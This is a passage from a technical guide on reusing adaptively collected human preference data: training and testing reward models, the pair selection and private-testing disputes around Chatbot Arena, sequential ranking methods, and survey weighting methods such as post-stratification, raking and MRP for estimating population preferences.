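Developers often train reward models for only a few passes over the data. Melikidze and colleagues used two, so weights could still make a difference in a setup like theirs. How much would depend on when training stops and how strongly the developer regularises the model, neither of which is related to how the collector chose the comparisons. Weights therefore do not reliably correct a large reward model the way they correct a win rate. This is another reason to compare the result with an unweighted model.

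### Human labels and other base models

None of these experiments tests the case that matters most here, which is training a new reward model on human comparisons that someone else collected adaptively.

The closest study to this case is *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* by Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), who used one language model to choose training data for another. One of their four datasets, SHP, contains 385,000 human preferences. For each comparison, they measured how far tuning had shifted a language model towards the winning response and away from the losing one, then kept the 10% of comparisons with the smallest shift. Models trained on this subset did better than models trained on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, and consistently better than models trained on subsets of the same size chosen by five other methods.

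So comparisons selected by one model can suit another, even with human labels. But the method ranks comparisons by how well the model agrees with the recorded winner, so it needs every label before it can select anything, and a collector deciding what to label next doesn't have those labels. The method also ranks comparisons where the model favours the loser first, whereas the near-ties in an adaptive dataset were only predicted to be near-ties.

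The base model also affects what a reward model learns from the same comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one that the same developer built on Llama with the same preference data scored "Freedom" highest.

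Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama systematically ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models, before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable.

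They did not study adaptive selection, but their findings suggest that where a selection rule collected few comparisons, a reward model may depend more on what its base model had already learned. Two reward models with different base models could therefore agree where there are many comparisons but disagree where there are few. If the data produce a good reward model from one base model, that is only weak evidence that they will do so from another.

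### How to test an inherited dataset

Start with a test set of randomly chosen comparisons, using the prompts and responses that the new reward model will have to score and labels from the people whose preferences it should predict. A held-out part of the adaptive dataset is not a substitute, because it has the same skew as the training data. Suppose four-fifths of real comparisons are easy, but four-fifths of the adaptive dataset is hard:

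| | Easy | Hard | Real mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model X | 95% | 60% | 88% | 67% |
| Reward model Y | 88% | 66% | 84% | 70% |

Model X is better for real use, but model Y would score higher on held-out adaptively collected data. Prompts in the test set should not appear in the training data.

The test set has to be fairly large. If two reward models disagree on 16% of comparisons and their accuracy differs by two percentage points, the test set needs about 1,600 comparisons for that difference to reach two standard errors.

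The next requirement is a random baseline. Few people can afford to label a random sample as large as the dataset they inherited, but they can make the comparison at a smaller size. Someone with 20,000 adaptive comparisons and a budget for 4,000 new labels might use 2,000 for the test set and 2,000 for training, then train on:

- the 2,000 random comparisons;
- 2,000 comparisons drawn at random from the adaptive dataset;
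- all 20,000 adaptive comparisons;
- all 20,000 adaptive comparisons plus the 2,000 random ones.

The two small training sets show whether an adaptive label is as useful for training as a random one, which is what reusability means. The two large sets are more relevant to the practical decision, because the adaptive labels are already paid for and may be worth using even if each one improves the model less than a random label would. If the collector saved the selection probabilities, a weighted version of the third run is worth adding.

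The small adaptive set should be drawn from all rounds, because the first 2,000 rows would mostly reflect how the selector behaved before it had learned much. The result still may not hold at larger sizes, since Lowell and colleagues found that success early in collection doesn't reliably predict success later. If there is enough random data, repeating the comparison at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

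Each of these runs should use several consumers, ideally including one from the selector's family, one from another family and one of a different size. If only the consumer from the selector's family benefits, the dataset is probably tied to that family. Each consumer also needs to be trained with a few random seeds. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, RewardBench 2 scores had a standard deviation of 0.011 when only the seed for reward model training changed, so a single run can't establish a difference of 0.01.

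The next step is to break the results down by region, using the groups that the audit found to be over- or under-selected. Suppose a test set of 2,000 comparisons includes 100 medical ones. The reward model trained on adaptive data might be right on 74% of all comparisons but only 60% of the medical ones, while the random baseline is right on 73% and 70%. Anyone building a medical chatbot who looked only at overall accuracy would miss a serious loss.

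With only 100 comparisons, the ten-point difference could be due to chance. If the models disagree on 30 of them, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points. Labelling 300 more randomly chosen medical comparisons would halve that error. The extra comparisons should count only towards the medical result, because adding them to the overall average would give medical questions too much weight.

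Accuracy on pairs may not be enough if the reward model will be used to tune a chatbot. Melikidze and colleagues found that one reward model scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2 (0.839 against 0.744) but produced much worse chatbots when they used it to label the training data. A short tuning run with each candidate reward model can reveal such problems if someone reads the chatbot's answers and checks its general abilities. The reward model's own scores would not have revealed the empty responses in the experiment by Oh and colleagues.

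If the adaptive data fall short in only one region, the cheapest fix is usually to label additional randomly chosen comparisons there and retrain. If they fall short in most regions and for every reward model trained on them, the user should spend the remaining budget on a random sample and keep the old data only if adding them improves test results.

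## Using the data as a benchmark or leaderboard

Developers can also use preference data to test a reward model, by checking how often it agrees with the recorded choices, or to rank the AI models that wrote the responses. Selection changes which comparisons the reward model is tested on and, in a ranking, which other models each AI model is compared with.

### Testing reward models on held-out comparisons

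Suppose 80% of the comparisons in a population are easy and 20% are hard, but a selection rule has reversed those shares in the test set.

| | Easy | Hard | Population (80% easy) | Test set (80% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 96% | 55% | 87.8% | 63.2% |
| Reward model 2 | 92% | 65% | 86.6% | 70.4% |

The skewed test set puts the wrong model first, as in the earlier example with reward models X and Y. Models 1 and 2 tie when about 29% of the test comparisons are hard, so a much milder skew would also reverse the order.

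To correct this, weight each comparison by its type's share of the population divided by that type's share of the test set. A test set of 1,000 comparisons contains 200 easy ones and 800 hard ones. Each easy comparison gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each hard one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Model 1 is right on 192 easy and 440 hard comparisons, so its weighted total is 192 × 4 + 440 × 0.25 = 878 out of 1,000. Model 2 is right on 184 easy and 520 hard comparisons, so its total is 866. Both totals match the population figures.

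The corrected result is less certain than you would expect from 1,000 labels, because it depends mainly on the 200 easy comparisons. If the models disagree on 8% of the easy comparisons and 48% of the hard ones, the 1.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Adding 800 easy comparisons would roughly halve the standard error, while adding more hard ones would barely reduce it.

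Group weights also work only if the selected comparisons are typical of their group. If the rule favored near-ties among the hard comparisons, the 55% and 65% are unrepresentative, and the user needs a selection probability for each comparison. Near-ties also limit how high any model can score. If 60% of people prefer one response, a reward model that picks the majority's choice will match a random annotator's label only 60% of the time. A score of 60% could therefore be the best possible on a test set of such near-ties but poor on one where annotators mostly agree.

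### When one model's mistakes define the test

Some test designers keep only the items that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose three reward models are each right on 80% of comparisons, and the designer keeps those that model A gets wrong. Model B has the same base model as A and makes half of the same mistakes, while model C's mistakes are unrelated to A's. On this test A scores 0%, B scores 50% and C scores 80%, although all three are equally accurate on the full set.

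Weights can't correct these scores, because the comparisons that A got right could not be selected. The designer would need to also label a random sample of those and combine the two parts in their true proportions, here 80% and 20%.

Selecting pairs the selector is uncertain about causes a milder form of the problem. If the selector's probabilities are accurate, it is right only about half the time on pairs it rates near 50/50, so a reward model with different strengths can easily beat it on them. Selecting pairs with the largest predicted gaps has the opposite effect, because an accurate selector gets nearly all of them right and similar reward models probably will too.

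*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 models, one at a time, to filter easy items out of test sets. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models could change considerably with the choice of filtering model. Filtering also disproportionately kept items on which annotators disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on the most disputed labels. The models are now outdated, but preference data have even more disputed labels than the tasks in that study.

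### Active testing

Selection can also make a test more efficient if the collector designs the selection for that purpose. In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues choose items to estimate one model's error rate with as few labels as possible. They are more likely to select items that the model probably gets wrong, and they weight the results to remove the bias this introduces. Because a model can be confidently wrong, they use a second model to help predict its mistakes.

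For reward model 1, 500 labels drawn uniformly give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 1.5 points. If each hard comparison is instead 3.4 times as likely to be drawn as an easy one, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, which would take about 750 labels with uniform sampling. This assumes that the collector already knows roughly how often the model fails on hard and easy comparisons.

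In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) compared several rules for choosing test items on synthetic data and found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than more adaptive rules. In *CELEUS*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues point out that many sequential tests update a confidence interval until it is narrow enough, then stop. A 95% interval used this way may contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

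To compare two reward models, a developer only needs to label the pairs on which they disagree. When both models prefer the same response, they are either both right or both wrong, so the label can't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose models 1 and 2 disagree on 16% of a pool. The developer labels 400 randomly chosen disagreements, and model 1 is right on 215 of them, or 53.75%. Its estimated lead over model 2 across the whole pool is then 16% × (53.75% − 46.25%) = 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points. With 400 labels chosen at random from the whole pool, the standard error would be 2 points.

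Those 400 labels would make a poor general benchmark. Model 1 scores 54% on them and model 2 scores 46%. A third reward model that is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would score about 75%. It would look far better than both, though it is more than ten points worse than either on the full pool.

### How Chatbot Arena chooses pairs and voters

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known example of using preference data to rank the models that wrote the responses. Visitors can pick one of two anonymous answers or choose "tie" or "both are bad", and they can continue the conversation before voting. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues reported 2.7 votes per user on the site, compared with about 2,400 conversations per annotator in Anthropic's HH dataset. A few busy annotators are therefore less likely to dominate Arena's results, although its voters are still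 volunteers.

Their rule for choosing pairs made the chance of showing a pair proportional to

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and s measures how variable its results are. If two pairs have the same s, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400.

Choosing pairs adaptively can be worth the extra work. In a simulation by Sargent and colleagues, concentrating votes on finding the best model raised the chance of identifying it with confidence from 38% to 52%.

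The 2024 rule may not apply to newer Arena votes. Arena lists most of the changes below in its changelog, and the sampling rules come from its April 2026 policy.

| Date | Change | What it means for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Limits on repeated prompts remove about 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to identify a model removes under 4% | Unfiltered votes may give different scores |
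| July 2025 | Weights depend on how often a battle appears | Intervals are wider and more models tie |
| September 2025 | Models tested before release get a "preliminary" label | These scores may still move |
| November 2025 | New rankings cover expert prompts (5.5% of the total) and eight occupational fields | Users can choose a closer match to their own prompts |
| April 2026 | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with extra exposure for new and leading ones | The 2024 formula doesn't give current probabilities |
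| May 2026 | Votes from direct chats count, after a trial that converted 10% of these chats into battles | The mix of prompts changes |

Arena now gives each model a unique "raw rank" based on its score, and a "rank spread" from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow.

### The dispute over exposure and private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. Researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, led the study. They found that some companies' models appeared in battles much more often than other companies' models. The highest daily share of battles for any one model was 34% at Google and OpenAI, 22.0% at xAI, 17.9% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka.

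Extra exposure makes a score more precise, since ten times as many votes shrink a confidence interval to about a third of its width. It doesn't raise the score by itself if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, but it does give the developer more prompts from the site's voters. The study estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

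To find out how useful such data are, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure gains on the live site. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a model trained on the questions Arena visitors ask will probably still do better with those visitors than with other people.

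LMArena also disputed a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about whether "open" includes models with only open weights. The study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, or 38.6% in total.

The more serious charge was that developers could privately test several unreleased versions on Arena and leave most of the scores unpublished. The study found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4's release, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard.

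How much this inflates scores is disputed. According to the study's summary, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points in simulation, but its detailed account gives about 50 points for 20 variants. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate. LMArena replied that the simulated boost depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, or a win rate of under 52%, and said that even this would disappear as new votes arrived.

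New votes reduce the effect of luck. Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants, and each score has a standard error of 11 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will seem about 17 points better than it is. If the test votes end up as only a tenth of that model's total, the inflation falls to less than two points.

A developer who tests ten variants that really differ can release the one Arena visitors like best, and new votes don't remove this advantage over a developer with only one attempt. LMArena sees it as a benefit that testing helps developers find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score. He also thought the hidden scores would help people judge how good each company is at building models.

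The researchers tested both effects on Arena itself. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. That gap is about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, as LMArena pointed out. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

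Arena's current policy lets every developer test multiple variants, subject to capacity. Arena still reports the results to the developer privately, and developers can withdraw a model during testing. The study had recommended publishing every score.

The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. When every pairing counts equally, a model's average win rate depends on which opponents remain, so retirements can change the ranking. Suppose model A beats ten related models 80% of the time and ten others 50% of the time, while model B beats all 20 of them 60% of the time. A leads with an average of 65%. If eight of the related models retire, A's average falls to 55% and B leads, though neither model has changed. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, so users can at least see which opponents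 have gone.

### What public vote releases let an outsider correct

Outsiders can recalculate rankings from the votes Arena has published. LMArena's example for its Arena-Rank package uses a release of about 140,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used public releases of 100,000 votes with prompts and about 1.9 million without them.

An analyst can use these data to change how much each opponent counts, leave out retired models, or check whether a single score per model fits the results. If a release includes prompt categories, the analyst can also reweight the votes to match a different mix of prompts. Suppose coding makes up 30% of the votes but only 10% of a company's own traffic. The analyst can give each coding vote a weight of 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and each other vote a weight of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. This works only if Arena's coding prompts resemble the company's.

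The public data also leave out much of what a full correction would need:

- Arena releases only a fraction of its votes. If that fraction isn't random, the number of votes for each pair in the release may not reflect how often the pair appeared on the site.
- The selection probabilities are missing, so the analyst has to estimate them from those numbers.
- Unpublished private tests can't be counted, so an outsider doesn't know how many attempts came before a successful model.
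- The releases don't show how visitors differ from the people whose preferences matter to the analyst.

Changing a few votes can also change which model ranks first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) analysed a release of 57,477 Arena votes and found that deleting five carefully chosen votes, or reversing three, changed the top model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* similarly reports that removing 0.003% of votes changed the top model.

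These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new leader to be ahead by more than the confidence intervals, they needed on average 13 times as many changes across their datasets. The result mainly shows that the leading models were almost tied. But Arena's filters remove thousands of times more votes than these worst cases required, so the choice of filters could easily decide a close contest for first place.

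### Rankings that stay valid as votes arrive

People check leaderboards repeatedly while votes are still arriving, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for one look at a fixed time. Each extra look adds another chance of seeing a misleading result. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the rankings 200 times. Methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false claim about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

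"Anytime-valid" methods keep the chance of ever making a false claim below a chosen level, however often someone checks the results. Many of them work like a series of bets. To test whether model A beats model B more than half the time, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets 20% of the current total on A in each vote between the two, gaining that amount if A wins and losing it if B wins. If A wins half the time or less, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 is therefore strong evidence that A is better.

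If A's true win rate is 60%, reaching $20 takes about 150 votes. If it is 55%, a 20% stake is too large for the money to tend to grow, but a 10% stake would reach $20 after about 600 votes. Because nobody knows this rate in advance, Khosravi and Huo average the results of five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%.

This approach also works when earlier votes determine which pair appears next. The gambler bets only when A meets B, and if A is no better than B, each bet is fair or unfavourable however the pair was chosen. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* applies such tests to adaptively chosen battles. Its method, SERPANT, selects pairs much as a tournament does, focuses on the models that are hardest and most important to separate, and can stop early once the evidence is strong enough.

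Ranking many models requires stronger evidence than comparing two. With 50 models, there are 2,450 possible claims that one is better than another. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate equally among these claims, so the gambler must reach $49,000 instead of $20. If the better model's true win rate is 60%, reaching that threshold takes about 540 votes for a single pair.

Khosravi and Huo's own method is for models that all answer the same questions in random order, so it can be used to test several reward models on a random set of comparisons. It lets a developer stop testing a model as soon as its place in the ranking is clear. It doesn't apply to battles or to adaptively chosen test items. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) also notes that scores can change between repeated runs, because the answers of models and AI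 judges are often partly random.

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) uses adaptive sampling to find every model that no other model beats on all of several skills. On Arena votes about coding, maths and following instructions, three models qualified. The algorithm chooses which model to study adaptively but draws its opponent at random from the full list, including models it has already ruled out, so the studied model's average win rate is always measured against the same list. Someone reusing such data would need to know which model in each pair was being studied, because the opponents' records come from a different mix of pairings.

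None of these methods makes old and new votes comparable if the site's visitors or prompts have changed.

### Checks before quoting a score

These checks apply to both reward model benchmarks and leaderboards, except where they mention only one:

- Compare the test's mix of prompts with the intended use. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that rankings vary substantially with the length and subject of the prompt, and that many apparent differences between models are within the margin of error.
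- Find out which model helped to choose the comparisons. A low score for that model or a close relative may reflect the selection, as may a high score if the rule looked for large gaps.
- Recalculate the result with reasonable alternative weights. If the order changes, report both results along with the mix that each one represents.
- Convert leaderboard points into win rates. In LMArena's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the next model by 26 points, which means an expected win rate of only 54% between them.
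- For two versions of the same model, use their direct comparisons if there are enough, since a single score per model tends to understate the gap between them.
- Don't rely on a high reliability coefficient if the collector paired items adaptively, because such pairing can inflate it.
- Record the date and the exact leaderboard. In July 2026, for instance, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

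A score quoted with this information might read: "Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124 (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131) in a basic Bradley–Terry fit to about 140,000 votes that Arena released in July 2025. The voters were volunteers who chose their own prompts."

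## Estimating what a population prefers

A company might use an existing preference dataset instead of a survey to estimate what share of its customers like cautious answers, or a researcher might use one to compare countries. The result depends on who labelled the data as well as on which comparisons they saw, and collectors rarely choose annotators to represent a particular population.

### Deciding what to estimate

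Li and colleagues define a population's preference on a single comparison as the probability that a randomly chosen member would prefer response B to response A. For a broader claim, such as "60% of British adults prefer cautious answers", readers also need to know whether it covers all adults or only those who use chatbots, medical questions or recipes, and cautious answers from one model or many.

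If adults pick the cautious answer 60% of the time on average, every adult might pick it on 60% of prompts, or 60% of adults might always pick it and the rest never do. The share of adults who usually prefer caution is 100% in the first case and 60% in the second. Telling these cases apart requires a dataset with many labels per person.

A reward model's average score isn't an answer to either question. Suppose a reward model scores the cautious answer three points above the direct one on one prompt, and one point below it on two others. The average gap is +0.33, which would correspond to a 58% preference for caution. But the three gaps separately correspond to 95%, 27% and 27%, which average 50%. A single prompt with a large gap can dominate the average score, but it has less effect on the average percentage because no percentage can exceed 100%.

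Converting each gap into a share before averaging fixes the arithmetic, but the result still describes the annotators who supplied the training labels. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences, so it cannot adjust for who they were.

### What a 50–50 result means

If half of the labels favour each response, people may be indifferent, or they may be split into two camps with strong preferences. A developer can use either response if people are indifferent, but if they are split, either choice will disappoint half the public.

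Asking the same people again helps to separate random choices from firm views. People who choose at random will repeat their first answer half the time, and people with firm views will always repeat it. If 75% of answers are the same the second time, about half the people have firm views and half are guessing. This assumes people aren't repeating their first answer from memory, so the second question should come some time later. More annotators per comparison would measure a 50–50 split more precisely but wouldn't explain it.

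Annotators' guesses don't always cancel out when their labels are combined. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels record no real opinion, or one the annotator made up on the spot. They found that inconsistent answers in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

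That is a large effect, but people with no firm view are still part of the population. It seems better to report them as a third category, "no stable preference", next to the shares for each response, than to drop them.

### Weighting two groups

Suppose a dataset records whether each of 1,000 people prefers a new response to an old one. Of these people, 900 are from group X and 100 are from group Y, but each group makes up half of the population.

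| | Group X | Group Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Prefer the new response | 540 (60%) | 20 (20%) | 560 (56%) |
| Weight per label | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
| Weighted number who prefer it | 300 | 100 | 400 (40%) |

The raw data show a majority for the new response, but the weighted data show a clear majority against it. An ordinary 95% interval around the raw figure runs from 53% to 59%, well above 40%.

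The effective sample size is 360. The standard error of the weighted share is about 2.2 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from group Y. Adding 100 more labels from Y would reduce it to 1.6 points, while adding 100 more labels from X would reduce it only to 2.1.

All of this assumes that the 100 people from group Y are typical of their group. Suppose instead that the collector used a rule for finding annotators with unusual views, like one of those that van der Meer and colleagues tested. If 50% of all of group Y prefer the new response, the true population share is 55%. The weighted estimate is still 40%, because changing how much group Y counts doesn't change which of its members are in the data.

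Weighting has made the estimate worse. Group Y's figure is 30 points too low, which lowers the total by 3 points in the raw data, where Y has a tenth of the weight, and by 15 points in the weighted data, where Y has half. The raw estimate of 56% is almost right only because its two errors happen to cancel.

If the collector saved each person's selection probability, the analyst can correct the figure within group Y before combining the groups. Mehrotra and colleagues do this by applying inverse-probability weights within each group to both labelled and unlabelled items, and their confidence intervals remain valid under adaptive sampling.

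### Post-stratification, raking and multilevel regression

The calculation in the table is called post-stratification. The analyst divides people into cells, such as women aged 18 to 34 with a degree, and gives each person a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. This requires population figures for every cell. It also assumes that within each cell, the people in the dataset have the same preferences on average as the people outside it.

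The census may give totals for each trait but not for every combination of traits. Raking needs only the totals for each trait. It scales the weights to match the population on each trait in turn. Matching one trait slightly disturbs the match on the others, so the process repeats until all of them match.

For example, take a sample of 500 young graduates, 200 young non-graduates, 200 older graduates and 100 older non-graduates. If half of the population is young and 40% are graduates, raking settles on these shares after a few passes:

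| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Older | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Raking gets the totals right but may get the four cells wrong. Errors in the cells don't matter if age and education each shift preferences by a fixed amount, because then the estimate depends only on the totals. But if young graduates really make up 30% of the population and choose a response 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 40% of the time, the true share is 52% and the raked estimate is 48.5%. Raking therefore assumes both that particular combinations of traits have no special effect and that people in the dataset are typical of their cell.

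Multilevel regression with post-stratification is useful when there are many cells and some are nearly empty. The analyst fits a regression that predicts preferences from people's traits. Each cell's estimate combines that prediction with the cell's own labels, which count for more when there are more of them. The analyst then averages the estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

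Suppose the regression predicts 40% for a cell, cells typically differ from their predictions by about 10 points, and all four people in this cell chose the response. Four labels are weak evidence, so the cell's own result gets about a seventh of the weight, and the estimate is 49% instead of 100%. With 400 labels, the cell's own result would get 94% of the weight.

This borrowing, known as partial pooling, assumes that the regression is a reasonable guide to the cells with few labels. The method also needs population figures for every combination of traits it uses. Like the other two methods, it can't detect that a collector chose atypical members of a cell. It does seem to be a better use of a small sample than inventing respondents with a language model. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) compared the two in a preregistered study and found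 in favour of pooling.

Which traits to adjust for matters more than which of these methods to use. Weighting on age removes bias only if age is related both to who gave labels and to what they prefer. A dataset's labelers may match the census on age, sex and ethnicity and still be mostly people who enjoy chatting with AI models.

### How small biases overwhelm large samples

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average from any sample, random or not:

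sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be a person's answer. The sample average is the population average of R × Y divided by the population average of R, which is the sampled fraction f = n/N. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. The formula requires accurate recorded answers but no assumptions about how people came to be in the sample.

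In a random sample, ρ is tiny, typically around 1/√N. Among volunteers it can be much larger and still look negligible. For example, if 100,000 people volunteer from a country whose 250 million adults are evenly divided between two answers, a ρ of 0.001 gives an error of 0.001 × 50 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. The sample is then about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. This happens if people who prefer the first answer are only about 10% more likely to volunteer.

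Meng found a correlation of about this size in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, where ρ for reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

An analyst can't calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. The calculation requires an outside figure for the true average, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. Meng suggests borrowing values of ρ from similar studies to see how large the error could plausibly be. In the example above, an analyst who thought ρ might be anywhere from −0.002 to 0.002 would have to allow for an error of five points either way. The value of ρ also differs from question to question, so a dataset might be accurate on whether people like bullet points and badly wrong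 on whether they like political neutrality.

### The vaccine surveys

COVID-19 vaccination offered an unusual chance to check large surveys against official records. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys' estimates of how many adults had received a first dose with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

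| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey collected 250,000 responses a week, but its estimates were only as accurate as those from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

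All three surveys used weights. The Facebook survey didn't weight on education, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points after weighting. But the Household Pulse weighted on education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and rural residence, which neither survey adjusted for, were part of the reason.

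They also reweighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The error grew by one point, leaving the estimate two points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at that time. Most of Axios–Ipsos's advantage therefore came from recruitment. Its panel started from a random sample of postal addresses, and Ipsos supplied tablets and internet access to people who had none.

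*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, argues that the data defect correlation is a poor guide to a survey's overall quality, because surveys have sources of error besides biased sampling and a survey that gets the level wrong may still track trends well. This is reasonable in general, but both large surveys here also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that the value they calculate includes other errors, such as those from question wording.

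The pattern also appeared in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared an online survey with a median of 25,000 responses to a designed survey with 2,700. The online survey was off by an average of 37 points and the designed survey by 14, which is still a large error.

A preference dataset with 200,000 labels resembles the Facebook survey more than Axios–Ipsos. It is also harder to check, because there is no official record of which chatbot answers people prefer.

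### When to weight a regression

Some questions are about a relationship, such as how much people's preference for an answer depends on its length. Analysts usually fit a regression to estimate this and have to decide whether to weight it. Danny Pfeffermann and other survey statisticians base the decision on whether the sampling is informative, meaning that selection is still related to the preferences people report after accounting for the regression's predictors.

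Suppose the analyst wants to know how often people prefer the longer answer when it has 100 extra words. In half of all such pairs, the extra words are useful and the longer answer wins 90% of the time. In the other half, they are padding and it wins 50%, so the overall rate is 70%. A selection rule that favours near-ties might fill nine-tenths of the dataset with padding pairs, which would lower the rate in the dataset to 54%. A regression on length alone would estimate 54%.

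If the collector had simply selected more pairs with a large difference in length, this problem would not have arisen, because the regression includes length.

A selection rule can satisfy Rubin's condition and still be informative if the regression leaves out some of the recorded data that the rule used. The analyst can add the missing variable, here the type of pair or the selector's prediction at the time of selection, and then average the results over the population's mix of pairs. Alternatively, the analyst can weight the data by the inverse of the selection probabilities, which brings the estimate back to 70% without needing to know why the rule preferred certain pairs.

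As in a Bradley–Terry fit, unneeded weights only add noise, so it is worth fitting the regression with and without weights. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the regression either omits something that affected selection or has the wrong form. The weighted result is then usually safer to report, since it estimates the result of fitting the same regression to the whole population.

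### Copying labels from underrepresented groups

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies post-stratification to training data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, calculates a weight for each group of annotators, rounds it to a whole number and copies each of the group's labels that many times. Any training program can then use the data without being modified.

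They tested it on 3,000 tweets, for which they already had people's judgements of whether each one was offensive and whether it was hate speech. From these judgements they simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people. Type A was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and type B was more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They then trained the same small language model on four versions of the data:

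| Dataset | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, same size | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the smaller unbalanced dataset, type A supplies two-thirds of the labels, so the weights are 0.5/0.67 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.33 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, which is why each B label appears twice.

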